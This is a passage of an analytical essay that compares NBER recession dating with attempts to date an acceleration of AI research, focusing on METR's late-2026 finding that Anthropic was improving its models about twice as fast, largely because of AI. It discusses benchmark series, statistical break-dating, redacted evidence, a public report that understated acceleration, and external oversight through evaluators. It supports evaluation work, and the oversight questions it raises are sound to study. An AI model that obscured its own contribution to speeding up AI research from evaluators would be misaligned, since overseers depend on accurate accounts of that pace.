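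Of the reasons people believe the committee, its use of public data may be the hardest to do without. The committee can meet in secret because the six main series are public, so economists who doubt a date can check it. Michaillat, Romer and Romer, and the White House economists of 2004 all did this without asking the committee for anything. If only the committee had the figures, outsiders would have to rely on its members' honesty, and critics would have much better reason to object to the secrecy. Outsiders cannot check the findings of a reviewer who relies on an AI company's internal data.

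## Whether AI acceleration has a turning point that can be dated

The NBER's committee can date the start of a recession by the peak that economic activity reaches before it falls. AI capabilities have kept rising, so an acceleration is a change in how fast they rise, and no peak marks its start. A body that dated AI acceleration would face this problem even if it had access to every company's records.

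The invented figures below show the difference. Each row covers half a year, and the brackets give the change since the row above.

| Half-year | Economic output | AI index, faster pace | AI index, one-off jump |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 2 | 101 (+1) | 107 (+7) | 107 (+7) |
| 3 | 102 (+1) | 114 (+7) | 114 (+7) |
| 4 | 103 (+1) | 121 (+7) | 121 (+7) |
| 5 | 102 (−1) | 128 (+7) | 128 (+7) |
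| 6 | 101 (−1) | 142 (+14) | 149 (+21) |
| 7 | 102 (+1) | 156 (+14) | 156 (+7) |
| 8 | 103 (+1) | 170 (+14) | 163 (+7) |

Output peaks in half-year 4, and anyone can find the peak because the changes go from positive to negative. The "faster pace" index gains 7 points each half-year until half-year 5 and 14 points after that, so a researcher has to know that 7 was the normal pace to see the break. The other AI index gains 21 points once, perhaps from one unusually large model, and then returns to its old pace. Both AI indexes stand at 156 in half-year 7. Because companies release models at irregular intervals, a researcher might have scores only for half-years 5 and 7, and could not tell the lasting speed-up from the one-time jump.

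Errors in the scores make an acceleration harder to date. If each score can be wrong by 3 points, the change between two scores can be wrong by 6, and a measured gain of 10 points could come from either the slower or the faster pace. Economists have similar trouble when activity is flat around a peak, but they only have to decide whether a change is above or below zero. Someone looking for an acceleration has to compare two estimated rates, each with its own error.

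Switching from dollars to logarithms also doesn't move a peak in GDP, but a change of scale can make an acceleration disappear. If the longest task a model can complete goes from one hour to two, four and eight, the gain in hours keeps growing but the doubling time stays the same. Epoch AI took logarithms of METR's time horizons before it looked for a break, so it counted steady doubling as steady progress. An index has no natural unit that would determine which scale to use. Epoch AI scaled its index of mathematics benchmarks so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 130 and GPT-5 scored 150, which makes a point a twentieth of the distance between those two models. Only the statistical model behind the index supports the assumption that a point means as much progress at 110 as at 160.

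The pace may also rise gradually, without a break. Across the three measures that sped up, Epoch AI got the best predictions from two straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for all others. The line for reasoning models began with a one-off jump and then rose two to three times as fast as the other. But several other accelerating curves did well on individual measures, and most of the accelerating curves Epoch AI tried are smooth. On a smooth curve, a committee could only date the crossing of a threshold, such as the month when the pace reached double the old one, and the date would depend on the threshold it chose.

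### Depth, diffusion and duration of a speed-up

The NBER has never set a numerical threshold for a "significant" decline, but Anthropic has published one for a speed-up in AI progress. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, describes this threshold, which is part of the company's Responsible Scaling Policy, a policy that links safety measures to what its models can do. The threshold is met if Anthropic observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to AI research, and the gain plausibly comes from AI.

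Whether growth has doubled depends on the baseline. Growth of 28 points a year is twice a baseline of 14 points but only about 1.6 times a baseline of 18. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR acknowledged that its baseline, Anthropic's growth between 2023 and 2025, may have been unusually low. The NBER's committee does not need such a baseline because it compares economic activity with its own recent peak.

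The phrase "observe or expect" also affects the date. On 10 November 2026 Anthropic told investors that it had met the threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and on what it expected from future models. A day earlier, the company had written that its newest released model had not met the threshold, though it called this assessment uncertain. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, points out that the two statements are compatible. The earlier one assessed a single model, while the investor filing also covered progress that Anthropic still expected to make. The NBER's committee would not have set a date based on the investor filing, because the committee counts only what has already happened.

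For AI, diffusion means spread across developers and across skills. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR's estimate of the speedup fell from nearly 2 times for Anthropic to 1.4 times when it included models from all developers. To explain the difference, METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would make its later gains look bigger, or that its models may be less closely tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' models.

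The speed-up also covers a narrow range of skills. Epoch AI found no speed-up on only one measure, WeirdML, in which a model gets five attempts to submit working code and cannot use outside tools. Companies have not concentrated their recent training on working under those limits.

By the NBER's standard, a speed-up confined to a few skills or one company would not count. But the feedback that worries people happens inside a company, so a large speed-up at one leading developer could matter more than a mild one at all of them. A dating body would have to decide whether to date the speed-up of the industry or of its fastest company, since the two could start at different times.

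Using duration as a criterion raises the question of how to treat a temporary speed-up. Suppose time horizons double every three and a half months for two years and then go back to doubling every seven months. By the end of the two years, the horizon would be about ten times as long as it would have been at the slower pace, and that ratio would persist. A committee that adapted the NBER's test by imagining the old pace returning tomorrow would find that the extra progress remained. Whether such an episode should count depends on whether people care about the progress already made or the pace of progress over the next few years.

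### Series that break at different times

| Series | When it sped up | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI's index (ECI) | Around April 2024 | Leans on programming and mathematics |
| METR's time horizon | During 2024 | Unreliable for the best models |
| WeirdML | No speed-up found | About a year of data before reasoning models |
| Anthropic's index (AECI) | October 2025 | Depends on scores for unreleased models |
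| Code merged per contributor at Anthropic | Late 2025 to mid-2026 | Counts lines whatever their value |
| Share of Anthropic's research that Claude "leads" | February to August 2026 | Covers who does the work, not how fast it goes |
| Anthropic staff's estimates of their own speed-up | Doubled in the months before October 2026 | Informal and poorly calibrated |

These dates are about two and a half years apart, whereas the NBER committee's indicators peaked within a year of one another in 2007 and 2008. This is partly because the first four series measure what models can do and the others measure how Anthropic's staff work, which could change well before or after the models improve.

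Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* found that the best score on the ECI grew about 90 per cent faster after April 2024 than before, at roughly 15 points a year. A later Epoch AI estimate, with data to September 2026, gives about 14 points a year since September 2024. On this index, progress sped up once, around the arrival of reasoning models, and has been steady since. That is evidence against a second break in late 2025, at least for released models.

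METR's time horizons seemed to show a larger speed-up. In January 2026, METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* put the doubling time at about 196 days since 2019, 131 days since 2023 and 89 days since 2024. Growth is faster the later the starting point, but either a gradual or a sudden acceleration could produce that pattern. In March METR corrected its modelling and cut the values for recent models by up to 20 per cent. At a doubling time of 89 days, a 20 per cent cut moves a model back by about a month, much as revisions moved the 2001 employment peak from March to February. In June 2026 Anthropic's *When AI Builds Itself* put the doubling time at roughly four months.

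The larger problem is that METR can measure the limit of a model's ability only if the model fails some of its tasks, and Claude Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest. According to Understanding AI, METR estimated the model's time horizon at 12 hours, with an interval from 5 to 66 hours. At a doubling time of 89 days, that interval covers about 11 months of progress. METR has since warned that its measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. The series therefore became least precise in the months when a second break would have appeared, and Understanding AI concluded that the apparent acceleration of early 2026 could be a statistical artefact.

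The speedup estimated from Anthropic's index depends heavily on where the analyst puts the break. When the company released Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, it published estimates for several possible dates. With the break at Claude Opus 4.5, growth rose from 15.5 to 28.8 points a year, slightly less than double. With the break at Opus 4.6, a few months later, it rose from 15.7 to 67.4 points, more than four times the earlier rate. The later break gives a larger increase because fewer models, including one very strong one, determine the new trend.

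The estimates also changed as new models entered the data. Zvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* notes that in autumn 2026 the estimated speed-up rose from at least 1.5 times to about 1.7 and then 1.9 within roughly six weeks. The rise to 1.9 came from including unreleased Anthropic models. A committee that had announced the 1.5 figure would not have had to withdraw it, but it would have described a much milder event.

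Anthropic's measure of who leads its research is the newest of these series. The company used its own models to rate the share of its AI research and development that Claude "leads", and they put it at under 1 per cent in February 2026 and 26 per cent in August. Rodriguez explains in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that Claude was doing that work under human supervision. Even if the ratings are right, a team could hand a quarter of its projects to Claude and finish them no sooner than before, so the series is better evidence of a change in how Anthropic works than in how fast it works.

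Total revenue growth can accelerate even when no individual company's growth does. If one company has revenue of 1 that grows tenfold a year and another has revenue of 9 that triples each year, their combined revenue grows 3.7-fold in the first year, 4.9-fold in the second and 6.9-fold in the third. Todd describes something similar in AI, where total revenue growth moved towards Anthropic's usual rate of about tenfold a year as Anthropic's share of the total grew. He wanted to see whether Anthropic could keep up that rate once it could no longer take customers from OpenAI.

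### What staff say about their own speed

In informal Slack polls in October 2026, Anthropic employees using the company's most capable internal model estimated that they were about 12 times as productive as they would have been without AI. That was double what staff had reported a few months earlier for Claude Mythos 5, according to The Indian Express. Infobae reported that METR treated the polls as very weak evidence because people answered with little effort and because a faster employee does not make the whole company faster by the same amount.

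A rule of thumb from the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt, which Kwa (2026) used in an analysis of Anthropic's code, shows the gap. If the company's computing power stays the same, the pace of research rises with the speed of its researchers raised to the power 0.55. Twelve raised to that power is about 3.9, so if the polls were accurate, Anthropic should have been progressing nearly four times as fast, about double METR's estimate. Either the staff overestimated their gains or much of the extra work added little to the models.

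METR had criticised an Anthropic survey before, when the results pointed the other way. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic argued that the risk of Claude Opus 4.6 automating research was very low. The model had done so well on Anthropic's tests that they no longer settled the question, and the case rested mainly on a survey of 16 staff, according to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*. METR objected to the small sample, the coarse answer options and the framing of the questions. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". METR agreed that the risk was very low, but on other evidence.

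Better questions might not fix a deeper problem, which is that people can misjudge how much AI speeds them up. In a METR trial published in 2025, experienced programmers thought AI tools had made them about 20 per cent faster, when the tools had slowed them down by about the same amount. Those programmers were new to the tools and Anthropic's staff are not, so the error may be smaller now. If the error is roughly constant, the change between two polls could still be informative even when each figure is too high. But Anthropic would have to ask the same people the same question each time, and informal polls do not guarantee that.

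Counting output avoids relying on people's opinions, but it has other problems. Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–24. Kwa, who works at METR, used a standard economic model to estimate the resulting gain in research at about 2.8 times, the square root of eight. This assumes that researchers had spent half their time coding and that AI helped with nothing else. The estimate changes little if coding and other work are somewhat better or worse substitutes for each other.

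The estimated gain in research changes more if the new code is worth less than the old. Nate Rush, a colleague of Kwa's, suggested that AI might write 1.5 times as many lines for the same job and that half of the code might have very little value. That would leave about 2.5 times as much useful code and a research gain of about 1.6 times. Kwa thought the gain was probably above two, but others at METR disagreed. The same count of code could therefore mean a gain of more or less than two times for Anthropic's researchers.

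### The case that there has been no lasting break

The philosopher Toby Ord has made the most direct argument against a change in trend, which distinguishes a jump from a faster pace. Anthropic trained Mythos in a much larger run than its earlier models, and larger runs usually bring a one-off gain. If the trend line allows for this gain, Anthropic's pace is still about 1.4 times the old one, instead of nearly twice, according to Rodriguez.

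Zvi grants that someone who looks only at public models could see a single jump at Mythos and otherwise no change in pace. He thinks the unreleased models rule this out, because their scores kept rising faster than the old trend. This is the right kind of evidence to distinguish a jump from a speed-up, since the two indexes in the invented example diverge permanently only after the jump is over. But the argument depends on models that outsiders cannot test.

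Others accept that progress sped up but doubt that it will stay fast. Companies have recently put far more computing power into reinforcement learning, and they cannot keep increasing it at the same rate for long. Ord has also argued that much of the recent growth came from letting models use more computing power to answer each question, which runs into similar limits. On this view, progress will fall back to its earlier pace and historians will see 2024–26 as a temporary boost, a prediction that data from those years cannot refute.

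The evidence for a lasting break has persuaded some people who did not expect it. Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up research by 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026 and later said he had been seriously wrong. The economist Karthik Tadepalli used public data to compare Anthropic's gains with those of other companies, expecting to cast doubt on METR's result, but the comparison convinced him. The evidence for a break in 2024 is strong because several public measures show it. The evidence for another in late 2025 is weaker for outsiders because it comes mainly from one company and the ECI shows no sign of it. No series can yet show that the faster pace will last.

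### No earlier accelerations to learn from

The NBER's committee could compare the 2001 downturn with six recent recessions, but nobody knows how large a typical AI acceleration is, how long it lasts or how often an apparent one fades. Michaillat's method for detecting recessions failed when he gave it only five to learn from, and a body dating AI acceleration would have fewer than five past cases.

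The 2024 speed-up is already a useful case. People probably caused it, so it can serve as a near miss, like the slowdown of 2023–24 in Michaillat's data. Any method that would have declared AI-driven acceleration in 2024 is probably wrong. Other developers could supply more cases if they speed up as Anthropic did, though these would not be independent, since companies copy one another's methods. Human judgement also needs fewer examples than a formula does. The committee recognised the two-month recession of 2020 although it had never seen one that short.

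### Data that only companies hold

Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said the company removed so much of the evidence from METR's published assessment because the details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster, which would make the risks worse, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that this made METR's work harder for others to check. The NBER committee has never faced a similar trade-off, because publishing payroll figures does not cause a recession.

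A defender of private data could answer that official statistics rest on private data too. The Bureau of Labor Statistics does not publish what each employer reports, and economists still trust the totals. A statistical agency for AI could collect scores and research data from every developer in confidence and publish only the combined figures. This would work less well than it does for employment, because only a handful of companies train the most advanced models, and a total for five companies could reveal a lot about each one. It would also require a law, or an agreement that rival developers had reason to keep.

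McCandlish's answer is to rely on outside evaluators, who understand more when they can see more. But access alone does not settle the question. METR wrote that much of the evidence Anthropic withheld had several plausible interpretations, and that both its researchers and Anthropic's were unsure how to combine it.

Companies could also agree to publish one comparable measure. Zvi's *AI #196* reports that in November 2026 OpenAI released figures showing how the perplexity of its models in pretraining had improved over time, and asked other developers to do the same as a way to track the pace of progress. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts the next piece of text, so lower is better. Companies can compute it for any model without running out of hard questions. But pretraining comes before reinforcement learning, which Epoch AI associates with the speed-up of 2024, so a perplexity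 series could have missed that break entirely.

### Naming a cause

The committee declared a recession in June 2020 without having to show that the pandemic had caused it, but declaring that AI is speeding up AI research would mean identifying AI as the cause.

The usual way to support the claim that AI caused a speed-up is to rule out other explanations. METR was confident that faster growth in training computing power had not caused Anthropic's speed-up. Hiring, new data or a research breakthrough might have started it, but Rodriguez reports that these could not explain why it had lasted. The timing also fits AI as the cause, since the speed-up began around October 2025, when Claude became able to write code on its own for hours at a time. METR still thought that other causes probably played a large role in late 2025, and attributed most of the acceleration to AI only by October 2026. Progress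 may therefore have sped up as much as a year before AI became the main reason, and a committee would have to say which of the two it was dating.

There is also no single correct way to divide the credit for a speed-up among its causes. Suppose better AI tools and a larger staff each make research 1.5 times as fast, and the two effects multiply, so research goes 2.25 times as fast. Without the tools it would go 1.5 times as fast, so the tools account for 0.75 of the total gain of 1.25, or 60 per cent. By the same reasoning the larger staff also accounts for 60 per cent, and the two shares add up to 120 per cent. Estimates of how much of a speed-up is due to AI therefore depend on the convention the researcher uses to remove the overlap.

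The committee makes some judgements about causes, such as when it discounts the effects of strikes. Anthropic's policy requires only that AI be a plausible cause, which is easier to establish than AI's precise contribution.

A stronger reply is that an AI company can run experiments on itself, which, as Koopmans pointed out, economists cannot do with a whole economy. It could withhold its newest model from randomly chosen projects for a few months and compare their results with the other projects', much as METR randomly assigned programmers' tasks to be done with or without AI. The trial would miss any gain that one team's AI work passed on to the rest of the company, and the teams without the model would probably fall behind. A company racing its rivals would have to accept that delay to find out how much of its speed came from AI.

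## METR's November 2026 finding on Anthropic compared with a recession date

On 5 November 2026 METR published the closest thing yet to a recession announcement for AI. It concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had before October 2025, probably mainly because of AI. METR is a private organisation with no legal mandate, like the NBER's committee, and its report came 13 months after the date it gave for the change. But METR studied only one company, which supplied the evidence and had the right to remove non-public information from the report.

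### How METR carried out the assessment

In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic said it did not believe its models had crossed the threshold in its safety policy at which AI doubles the pace of progress. It invited METR to examine that claim, as Rodriguez recounts. According to Bot Mutiny, the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked on the assessment from 12 August to 29 October. METR gave Anthropic a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic chose what to remove before publication.

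Zvi reproduces METR's list of the data it saw. Together the data let METR test several explanations for faster progress:

| Evidence | Question it bears on |
|---|---|
| Benchmark scores for released and unreleased models | Are capabilities rising faster? |
| Computing power used in training | Does more hardware explain the rise? |
| Headcount, and records of which staff produced which advances | Does hiring explain it? |
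| Past gains in the efficiency of training methods | Is the research itself going faster? |
| Code output and spending on AI agents | How heavily do staff use AI? |
| Staff surveys and about 15 interviews | How much do staff think AI helps? |
| Internal documents on research that AI did by itself | Can AI contribute without people? |

Anthropic withheld a few items that it considered too sensitive, and the interviews left out particularly sensitive topics. METR depended on two Anthropic researchers to collect data, run analyses and comment on its work, and it believed they knew more than anyone else about measuring the company's acceleration. A small team could hardly have made sense of so much data in eleven weeks without them, but METR's understanding of the evidence therefore came partly from the company it was reviewing.

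The benchmark scores covered three unreleased Anthropic models, which METR calls Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4. They finished training in July, August to September, and September to October, respectively, according to The Indian Express. Some of the most important evidence did not exist when METR started work.

### The estimate and its three ranges

METR estimated that scores on the AECI, Anthropic's benchmark index, had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* quotes METR's plainer summary that Anthropic seemed to have made as much progress on benchmarks in the past year as between October 2023 and October 2025.

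METR's overall judgement was that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025. Three different ranges surround these figures, and they are easy to confuse:

| Range | What it describes |
|---|---|
| 1.5 to 2.8 times | Statistical uncertainty about growth in the index (95 per cent confidence interval) |
| 1.1 to 2.9 times | Results when METR analysed the index in other ways |
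| 1.3 to 3 times | Values that would not surprise METR, given all the evidence it saw |

The second range, 1.1 to 2.9 times, is the most useful check on the headline figure because it covers other methods of analysis METR could reasonably have chosen. A confidence interval allows for noise in the scores but takes the method as given. The low end would hardly be an acceleration, while the high end would mean Anthropic is making almost three years of progress in one.

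METR had not expected a clear acceleration, because research gets harder as the easy gains run out and because progress depends heavily on growth in computing power. Most of the METR staff on the project came to accept the estimate of about a twofold acceleration, but the team still disagreed about it, according to the German translation of METR's summary in uncutnews' *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*.

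The summary also lists reasons the estimate could be wrong. METR may have underestimated the acceleration because some growth rates had recently risen again and the index has sometimes risen more slowly than AI's real-world effects. It may have overestimated the acceleration because the index concentrates on tasks with checkable answers or Anthropic's progress from 2023 to 2025 was unusually slow.

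Ramez Naam, a sceptic of fast AI timelines, thinks benchmarks overstate what AI can do in ordinary work. His *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* uses internal data from OpenAI and Google. Inside OpenAI, the length of real tasks that AI could complete at an 80 per cent success rate grew much more slowly from June to October than forecasts from METR's benchmark chart implied. This is compatible with METR's finding, which was limited to well-specified tasks and is therefore narrower than "AI progress has doubled". Naam points out that Anthropic has not released comparable data.

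### How much of the speed-up METR attributes to AI

METR's best guess, which it called very uncertain, was that AI caused about 80 per cent of the acceleration by October 2026. If the pace is 1.9 times the old one, AI accounts for about 0.7 of the 0.9 increase, and without AI Anthropic would have reached only about 1.2 times the old pace.

Staff told METR that AI mostly sped up research by assisting people. It could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of training a model, though researchers saw early signs that it might soon.

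Cotra, who works at METR but did not work on the assessment, calculated how much faster Anthropic's researchers would have to work for overall progress to double. She treats progress as the sum of growth in the computing power used for training and improvements in methods that get more out of the same computing power. Suppose each contributes 1 unit of progress a year. If the total doubles from 2 to 4 and computing power still contributes 1, methods must contribute 3, so research on them must go three times as fast. If methods had contributed two-thirds of the original total, research on them would have to go 2.5 times as fast. Cotra uses a range of 2 to 3 to allow for uncertainty about the size of the speed-up and AI's share of it.

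Researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. Cotra assumes that labour and computing power for experiments matter equally, so the pace of research rises with the square root of labour. Her range of 2 to 3 times the pace therefore requires 4 to 9 times as much labour. She raises this to about 10 times because new methods get harder to find, and faster research uses up the easy ones sooner.

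Cotra's figure is close to the 12-fold gain that Anthropic's staff reported in Slack polls. By Greenblatt's rule of thumb, a 12-fold gain makes research 3.9 times as fast. If better methods provide half of all progress and computing power grows as before, overall progress would be (3.9 + 1) ÷ 2, or about 2.5 times as fast, which is within METR's range. The polls are still weak evidence, and Cotra's calculation cannot confirm that progress doubled, because she assumed it did.

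### Where the October 2025 date comes from

METR's summary gives a margin of error for the size of the increase in growth but not for its date. METR used October 2025 as the dividing point, and Rodriguez describes a chart whose slope suddenly about doubles around that month.

An analyst can take the dividing line from outside the data, such as the month when Claude became able to write code for hours by itself, but this risks missing the real bend. Alternatively, the analyst can search the data for the month where a bent line fits best. Noise will make some month look like a bend even when the underlying trend is steady, so a search tends to exaggerate the change, and an ordinary confidence interval does not account for this exaggeration.

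Epoch AI used a formal rule for one of the curves it fitted to several measures of AI progress, including METR's time horizon. A program compares a straight line with a line that bends once and accepts the bend only if it improves the fit enough to justify the added complexity, so the result can be no break. METR's comparison of the periods before and after October 2025 takes that date as given. The 1.9 is therefore the size of a break at that date, and the comparison does not test whether October, December or the following April fits best.

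Later data give some support to a date in late 2025. Anthropic's April 2026 estimate, with the break at Claude Opus 4.5, implied that growth had sped up by a factor of 1.86, to 28.8 points a year. Seven months and several models later, METR found a factor of 1.9 and a trend of about 29 points a year. If one unusually strong model had caused the April estimate, the estimate should have fallen as more models came out.

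dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, a thread on the forum LessWrong, had Claude redraw METR's chart with different trend lines and found that a later break also matched the scores well. That version has a jump when Claude Mythos arrived in the spring of 2026, about half a year after METR's break, followed by growth 1.63 times as fast as before, a smaller acceleration than in METR's version. dprkay accepts that METR ruled out a jump with no change of pace afterwards.

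In the same post, dprkay questions how much new information the unreleased models add. Model 2 and an early version of Model 3 have the same dates as public models and score only 1.6 to 1.7 points higher, about three weeks of progress at the current trend. dprkay thinks each is a different version of the public model with the same date. If so, the chart has fewer independent points than it appears to.

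### A speed-up that arrived a year late

nostalgebraist (2024), in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread that began in 2024 and is still running, proposed a different cause after METR published. Separating the scores on the ECI, Epoch AI's public index, by company shows that OpenAI's models caused the industry's break in 2024. Anthropic's did not speed up in 2024, but they did in late 2025, and the public scores show it without any help from Anthropic's index or its unreleased models.

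OpenAI and Anthropic each sped up once, by a factor of about two, roughly a year apart. OpenAI's speed-up came with reasoning models and large-scale reinforcement learning, when AI agents were too weak to do much research. nostalgebraist asks why Anthropic's later speed-up should not have the same cause.

METR accepts that other causes mattered in late 2025 but thinks AI was the main cause of Anthropic's speed-up by October 2026. It argues in part that the other causes could not explain why the speed-up lasted. But by nostalgebraist's account, OpenAI's scores kept rising at the faster pace after 2024, so a change in training methods can apparently raise the pace for a long time. The duration of Anthropic's speed-up is therefore poor evidence that AI caused it.

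METR had evidence besides duration, but Anthropic redacted most of METR's reasoning about the cause. Outsiders can use the public data to check that Anthropic sped up, as nostalgebraist did, but they cannot check the 80 per cent figure.

### METR's report beside the 2008 announcement

The committee's announcement of December 2008 is a good comparison, because the delay was almost the same.

| | Recession, announced December 2008 | Anthropic's acceleration, announced November 2026 |
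|---|---|---|
| Who decided | Seven economists on a standing committee | A temporary METR team |
| Legal mandate | None | None |
| What it covers | The whole US economy | One company |
| Evidence | Several public series | Several kinds of internal data |
| Date given | Peak in December 2007 | Faster growth since October 2025 |
| Delay | 12 months | 13 months |
| Size of the change | No single figure | 1.9 times on the index |
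| Cause | None named | AI, about 80 per cent |
| Disagreement among members | Not published | Acknowledged |
| Forecast | None | No clear bottleneck in the next 12 months |
| Who could cut the text | Nobody outside the committee | Anthropic |

The delays have different causes. The committee spent most of 2008 waiting for mixed indicators to become consistent. METR started about ten months after October 2025 and published a week after it finished, so most of the 13 months passed before its assessment began. According to ETV Bharat, Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder who defended the redactions, wrote that Anthropic had started the process earlier in the year because it expected progress to keep speeding up. An earlier start would have helped only up to a point, because the later unreleased models were the best evidence against a one-off jump. A report in June would have come too early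 to include them, like a committee announcement made before the October 2001 employment figures.

METR was more open about its doubts than the committee, which publishes no dissents. It published ranges, said that its team disagreed, and disclosed that one member had discussed a role at Anthropic and received an offer. That person declined the offer, and a colleague without the conflict of interest reviewed the work.

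METR also gave an opinion about the future, which the committee avoids doing. It saw no evidence that a shortage of ideas, computing power or data would stop progress over the next 12 months. But it said it was not confident in this conclusion, and its view of the possible bottlenecks had changed several times as it received more data.

The committee also has to announce a trough for every peak. METR's report describes a faster pace as of October 2026, but no one has the job of announcing when it slows. Without an agreed end date, people could keep citing "twice as fast" long after it stopped being true.

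METR's figure falls to 1.4 times when every developer is included, so its report is more like a finding that one large state is in recession than a finding that the whole country is. A recession in one large state could still matter a great deal to the rest of the country.

### What Anthropic removed

METR could freely publish its main conclusions. As it explains at the top of the report, it could also disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether any finding depended on them. Anthropic could remove any other non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. According to Bot Mutiny, the material METR saw but could not describe includes important intermediate measures, estimates of progress in training methods, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts.

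Readers would need the removed material to judge the cause and the outlook. The index scores were left in, so critics have concentrated on the index, although METR's strongest evidence was elsewhere. Zvi thinks METR was implying that it could make only part of its case in public. He may be right, but METR itself found much of the removed evidence ambiguous, so the full report might not have persuaded more people.

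METR was also unable to finish checking how Anthropic divided its computing power between improving capabilities and safety work, because Anthropic dropped that part of the plan midway through, before METR had reached any conclusion. The NBER's committee can stop looking at a series it finds unhelpful, but no government agency can tell it to.

METR takes no payment for this work, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models, which METR used mostly to analyse data. Its need for access is a more serious source of pressure. METR acknowledged that its willingness to criticise redactions could affect whether companies give it access again. Economists, by contrast, can criticise the payroll survey and still download the next month's figures.

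Outsiders have few ways to get the missing evidence. Even Cotra, a METR employee, had not seen the unredacted report. Zvi wants Congress to read it and supports the writer Kelsey Piper's suggestion that Congress subpoena Anthropic.

### Nine verdicts in nine months

METR's finding was one of several official or semi-official verdicts on Anthropic during 2026. The first dispute was about automation. In its February risk report, Anthropic rated the risk from automated research as very low, and in May METR (2026) concluded that the report did not adequately support this rating. METR objected, among other things, that Anthropic had overlooked how much AI could speed up research before fully automating it. By August, the dispute was about that speedup.

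*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public and private versions of the August risk report. In the public version, Anthropic acknowledged a significant speed-up from AI but put it at less than twofold. Its central estimate in the private version was only slightly under two. Anthropic thought that estimate was more likely too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure exceeded two.

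| Date in 2026 | Source | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| February | Anthropic's risk report | Risk from automated research very low |
| May | METR | February report does not adequately support its conclusion |
| August | Anthropic's public risk report | Less than 2 times |
| August | Anthropic's private risk report | Just below 2 times, possibly above |
| September | Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5.5 | At least 1.5 times |
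| Autumn | Anthropic's system card for Claude Haiku 5.5 | About 1.7 times |
| 5 November | METR | 1.9 times on the index, about 2 times overall |
| 9 November | Anthropic, on its newest released model | Threshold not met, with some doubt |
| 10 November | Anthropic, to investors | Threshold met |

The rise in the autumn figures, from 1.5 to 1.7 to 1.9, mostly reflects what each document counted rather than growing acceleration, since Anthropic's private estimate was already just below two in August. The 1.5 was a lower limit, and METR's 1.9 includes newer, unreleased models that the 1.7 left out, according to Infobae.

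METR calculated from the private August report that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97 times, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". Both descriptions are accurate, but a reader of the public version would conclude that Anthropic was safely below its threshold, when Anthropic's own staff thought it might be above. KSL quotes METR's conclusion that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring".

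The committee has also had to judge borderline numbers, but it doesn't publish a threshold, so nobody can accuse it of falling just under one. Anthropic's published threshold makes its policy easier to check, but it also makes the difference between 1.97 and 2.0 matter, even though METR's interval of 1.5 to 2.8 is too wide to distinguish them.

### Whether Anthropic crossed its own threshold

Anthropic's threshold is met when the company observes or expects a doubled pace of progress that is plausibly linked to AI. According to Rodriguez, Anthropic planned by then to have made its models harder to steal and to be monitoring everything in its own AI development. METR's finding therefore had consequences for Anthropic, unlike the committee's dates, which rarely affect anyone.

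Early in the week of METR's report, Anthropic wrote in the registration document for its planned stock market listing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. The day after METR published, Cotra argued that Anthropic had already met it. She has a strong case on the second condition, which requires only a plausible link to AI, because METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the speed-up.

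It is less clear whether Anthropic meets the first condition. METR's estimate of about two times uses March 2024 to October 2025 as its baseline. The policy's baseline is the fastest sustained rate before AI helped much, so the ratio would fall below two if an earlier, faster period counts. The word "expect" makes the condition easier to meet, because Anthropic can meet it before its pace has doubled.

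In its separate review of the August report, METR found it plausible that the July models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Anthropic's own position moved from "may imminently" to "met" within about a week. The dates alone cannot show whether METR's report caused this change, but Anthropic had read a draft of METR's findings and was about to sell shares to the public, so it had good reason not to appear to contradict them.

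McCandlish is also Anthropic's responsible scaling officer, in charge of applying the policy. He wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own, and that AI was speeding up research but "it's hard to say exactly how much". A company's agreement with a finding that obliges it to take precautions is normally strong evidence for that finding, but Anthropic's is a little weaker because investors might also like to hear that its products are improving twice as fast. He promised a report in the following weeks with Anthropic's own analysis of its pace, where it stood under the policy, and new security measures. The company's statement to investors on 10 November included some of this information, but not the analysis behind it.

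Cotra called METR's report the most important update on AI risk in the last couple of years. Zvi was less surprised, because staff at AI companies had been giving similar warnings for some time. He was more struck that METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration. Both writers were relying on METR's judgement, since neither could see the evidence behind it.

### What embedded evaluators would change

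In September 2026, during METR's assessment, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei called on the industry to slow the pace of improvement. As part of its commitment to this, Anthropic pledged to let third-party evaluators work inside the company. McCandlish wrote that the METR project was separate and had started much earlier, but that it showed why embedded evaluators were a good idea.

Embedded evaluators could shorten the delay. METR arrived ten months after the date it later chose and had to reconstruct what had happened. Evaluators already at Anthropic could have recorded the scores and the staff's use of AI every month, and asked the same survey questions each time. They could also have asked Anthropic to run a trial that withheld the newest model from some projects, which METR's team did not have time to do in eleven weeks.

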